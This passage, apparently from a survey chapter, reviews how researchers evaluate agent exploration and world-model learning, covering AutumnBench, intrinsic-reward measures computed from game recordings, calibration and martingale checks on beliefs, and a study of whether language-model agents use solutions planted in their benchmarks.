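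An agent can also do well by memorising actions that happen to work, without understanding why. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, therefore test agents on questions that go beyond what they did while exploring. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, 17 of them partly random. The agent explores each world without a reward for as long as it likes and can reset it at any time. It then faces one of three tests:

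- **Prediction:** The agent sees a partly hidden sequence of frames and chooses from six options what the hidden part of the last frame contains.
- **Change detection:** One of the world's rules changes during the test, and the agent must report when. It gets partial credit for a late answer and none for an early one.
- **Planning:** The agent must bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without being able to reset.

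The researchers tested 517 people and five leading models of 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People scored higher in all three kinds of test and explored differently. They reset every world at least once, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43. People tended to repeat similar actions after a reset, which suggests they were testing ideas under controlled conditions. In some prediction tests, the models detected that the new frames contradicted the rules they had inferred, but still answered according to those rules.

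The comparison favours people, because the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt. An agent may score low because it collected the wrong data or because it misread the right data. A designer could find out which by giving the agent's record to a better reasoner, much as Zou and colleagues kept an agent's questions but replaced its way of updating beliefs. The agent also knows before it explores which kind of test will follow, so the benchmark doesn't fully measure exploration without a purpose.

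### With stored records only

Sometimes the designer has only recordings of what agents saw and did. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) computed several possible rewards from such recordings instead of training a new agent for each one. They recorded seven agents in the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, and five of the seven in Minecraft. One agent acted at random, one did nothing, one pursued the game score, and the others received a curiosity reward with or without the score. The 26 combinations of agent and game produced 2.1 billion steps.

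The researchers shrank each image to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness and treated each distinct result as a state. They then calculated three quantities for each agent's whole record:

- **Input entropy** measures how evenly the agent's observations are spread over the distinct images.
- **Information gain** measures how much the record reduces uncertainty about which image follows each combination of image and action.
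- **Empowerment** measures how much information the agent's actions carry about the next image.

They compared these with the game score and with similarity to human players, defined as the number of distinct images that both the agent and the people saw, divided by the number that either saw. The correlations across all 26 combinations were:

| Quantity | With human similarity | With task reward |
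|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Matusch and colleagues conclude that intrinsic rewards may be a better guide than task rewards for building agents that behave like people. However, the correlations differ widely between games, which the overall figures don't show. In Montezuma's Revenge, the three quantities had correlations of only 0.00 to 0.19 with task reward. Including the agent that did nothing also inflates some of the correlations, because it scored lowest on almost everything. Without it, the correlation between input entropy and task reward in Montezuma's Revenge falls from 0.19 to about −0.12.

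In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest input entropy and information gain, probably because turning the camera at random produces many different images. Among the four agents that did anything, the one that earned the most task reward and behaved most like people had the lowest input entropy and information gain, although the differences in task reward were tiny. A designer who relied on either measure would have picked the random agent instead.

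The information-gain measure also counts each distinct transition once, on the grounds that these games are nearly deterministic. A screen of static would keep producing new transitions, so the measure would count noise as information. This may help explain why information gain and input entropy had a correlation of 0.95.

Later work used recordings of the full game state instead of shrunken images. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, 2025) let 24 adults and 26 children play Crafter, a simple game resembling Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without a goal or a visible score. They measured exploration by how much of the map each player visited and how many of the game's achievements, such as making a tool, the player unlocked. Among people, entropy and empowerment rose with the achievement scores, but information gain did not. The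 researchers suggest that a player can score high on information gain by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing.

That result is weak evidence about information gain as Lindley defined it. The study approximates information gain from how often a player has tried each action in each state, whatever the outcome, so a useless action counts as much as an instructive one. The links with entropy and empowerment may also result partly from how the study defines a state. The definition includes the player's inventory, so collecting more items produces more distinct states and often unlocks achievements.

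The researchers also trained an agent to maximise an estimate of state entropy. They measured lower state entropy for this agent than for the other trained agents, including one that pursued only achievements and health. The estimate came from a learned summary of the game, which was evidently a poor guide to the states the researchers counted.

### With no access to the truth

A designer who can't see the hidden state can still compare the agent's forecasts with what it observes next. An agent is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. After hearing one sound at the two doors, the agent gives a probability of 0.745 that the next will match. The next sound will match every time if it is always a copy of the first. If the forecast were right, ten matches in ten separate games would have a 5% chance, and 20 in 20 would have a 0.3% chance.

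An agent can be well calibrated without exploring usefully. For example, an agent that keeps watching a fair coin and gives heads a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but learns nothing from the flips.

The designer can also check the beliefs themselves, because an agent with a correct model expects its belief about a fixed unknown to stay the same on average. After one "left", this means

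$$0.745\times0.97+0.255\times0.5=0.85$$

An agent that hears only copies of one recording always raises its belief from 0.85 to 0.97. One such move doesn't prove there is an error, because a genuine second reading often has the same effect. But over many games the average belief should stay at 0.85, so designers can detect the error from the excess of 0.12.

The designer must not average over all games together. In half of them, the first sound is "right", the agent's belief in "left" starts at 0.15, and the replay lowers it to 0.03. These falls cancel the rises, so the average change is zero even though the agent is wrong to change its belief every time. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, avoid this by fitting a straight line to the changes:

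$$b'-b=\beta_0+\beta_1 b+\text{error}$$

The score is the slope $\beta_1$, which should be zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, so the agent's current belief predicts which way that belief will change. The agent with the recording has a slope of 0.34. An agent that forgets what it heard and returns to 0.5 has a slope of −1.

He and colleagues applied this to language models that reasoned about future events, debatable opinions and whether a conference would accept a paper. A separate model read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at its beginning and end. Positive slopes were widespread across models, prompts and subjects. Where the researchers knew the correct answers, higher slopes went with less accurate final beliefs.

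But a positive slope doesn't show what went wrong. Suppose an agent hears fresh sounds that are 85% accurate but treats them as only 65% accurate. After one "left", its belief is 0.65, and after the next reading its belief averages 0.705. Its slope is 0.37, about the same as for the agent with the recording. Yet this agent should give its evidence more weight, while the agent with the recording should give the replays none.

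A slope of zero is not conclusive either, because an agent that never updates its beliefs also has a slope of exactly zero. Errors in measuring the starting belief also push the slope down, since a belief rated too high at the start will seem to fall later. These errors can therefore give a biased agent a slope near zero.

Some errors cannot be detected from the observations. Suppose an echo makes the tiger seem to be behind the wrong door 85% of the time. Two readings still match with probability 0.745, as the agent expects, so its forecasts are calibrated and its beliefs pass the averaging check. Yet the agent will usually favour the wrong door. Only someone who can see behind the doors, or an agent that opens one, will discover the error.

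Wang and colleagues propose a test for a different failure, in which a system keeps collecting data without learning. The test tracks how new data change the estimated mutual information between the system's inputs and outputs, and signals when the change falls outside the expected range. The system can then adjust its sampling or split into separate processes.

### Noise, random actions and other rewards

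Controls make all these checks more informative. For example, designers can add a source of pure noise, such as a television showing random images, to see whether the agent mistakes randomness for something it can learn. The noise has to resemble what the agent will meet in use, because an agent that learns to ignore a flickering wall may still fail when its own actions affect the noise, such as by changing the television's channel.

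Another control is a random policy, which shows whether pursuing the reward works better than acting randomly. In noisy Mastermind, the surprisal agents did no better than this control. The comparison should be as even as possible. In Crafter, for example, the random player did nothing 47.5% of the time, to match how often people acted. But where progress takes a long sequence of deliberate steps, even a poor explorer may beat a random policy.

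The designer can also change only the reward and keep the agent and its training the same, as Laskin and colleagues did. If the results hardly change, something other than the reward is producing them. One reward can perform worse than another just because its settings were badly chosen, so the researchers tuned each method's settings separately.

### Do language-model agents use what they find?

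Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that today's language-model agents mostly explore by varying their outputs, not by choosing actions for what they would learn. The paper reports no experiments but proposes four tests:

| Question | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| Does the agent predict its environment? | It forecasts the result of each action, and the designer scores the forecast. |
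| Does it learn from what it observes? | Its errors on new cases fall more than those of an agent that did not see the observations. |
| Does it act in order to learn? | Among actions equally useful for the task, it prefers the more informative one, but not after the designer removes its intrinsic reward. |
| Does it keep what it learned? | Its accuracy survives when the designer clears its context, but not when the designer also wipes its stored memory. |

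The tests are meant for systems whose inner workings are hard to inspect, but the test of acting to learn may be difficult to apply to them, because an ordinary language model has no separate intrinsic reward to remove. Amayuelas and colleagues add that passing the tests would show how a system behaves but not what causes that behaviour.

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether agents make use of something valuable that they come across unexpectedly. They planted complete solutions in three existing benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, which has command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, which has software repairs, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents manage things like email and calendars, it was an extra command whose description said that it returned the complete solution. The researchers counted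 separately how often the solution appeared in the agent's view and how often the agent did anything with it. Across three models, the results were:

| Benchmark | Solution appeared | Agent used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The task score alone would not have revealed this. In AppWorld, GLM-4.7 completed 63.3% of its tasks without the planted command and 62.3% with it, even though the answer was available in every attempt that included the command.

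The researchers ruled out several simple explanations. Changing the randomness of the model's output made almost no difference. In SWE-Bench Verified, agents used the solution in only 7% of attempts, even when the file's name included an instruction to read it first. Agents instructed to look for the file and run it did so in 95% of attempts, so they were able to use what they found.

An agent might also ignore the file because it suspects a trap. The researchers had another model read what each agent wrote in the three turns after each time the solution appeared, and it found no case of suspicion. In most cases, the agents either never mentioned the solution or mentioned it without planning to look at it. This is good evidence against suspicion, though agents may not write down all their reasons. A planted answer may also be a poor test of curiosity, because a well-behaved agent might regard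 using it as cheating. In about 5% of the Terminal-Bench attempts where gpt-oss-120b saw the solution but left it alone, it said that it preferred its own approach. Designers could avoid this problem by planting a helpful document that anyone would expect the agent to read.

Several changes made agents more likely to use what they found. In Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the planted solution in 11% of attempts with little reasoning and 37% with extensive reasoning. A prompt to reflect when the file appeared raised the rate to 53%. The instructions that led to the most use of the planted solution also produced the best scores on the original tasks.

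Extra tools had the opposite effect. In SWE-Bench Verified, giving gpt-oss-120b a file-editing tool raised its success rate from 47% to 51% but lowered its use of the planted solution from 17% to 11%. Narrow training also raised success while reducing curiosity. On a single attempt, a model trained on AppWorld tasks succeeded on 44% of AppWorld tasks, compared with 35% for a model trained on more varied tasks. But over ten attempts, the AppWorld-trained model used the planted command at least once in 27% of tasks, compared with 42% for the other model.

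The three models date from 2025, and stronger ones may do better. Engländer and colleagues also tried to train the behaviour. They selected examples in which the agent explored first, they removed and restored files while it worked, and they inserted misleading steps from which it had to recover. None of these methods raised the rate at which agents used what they found.
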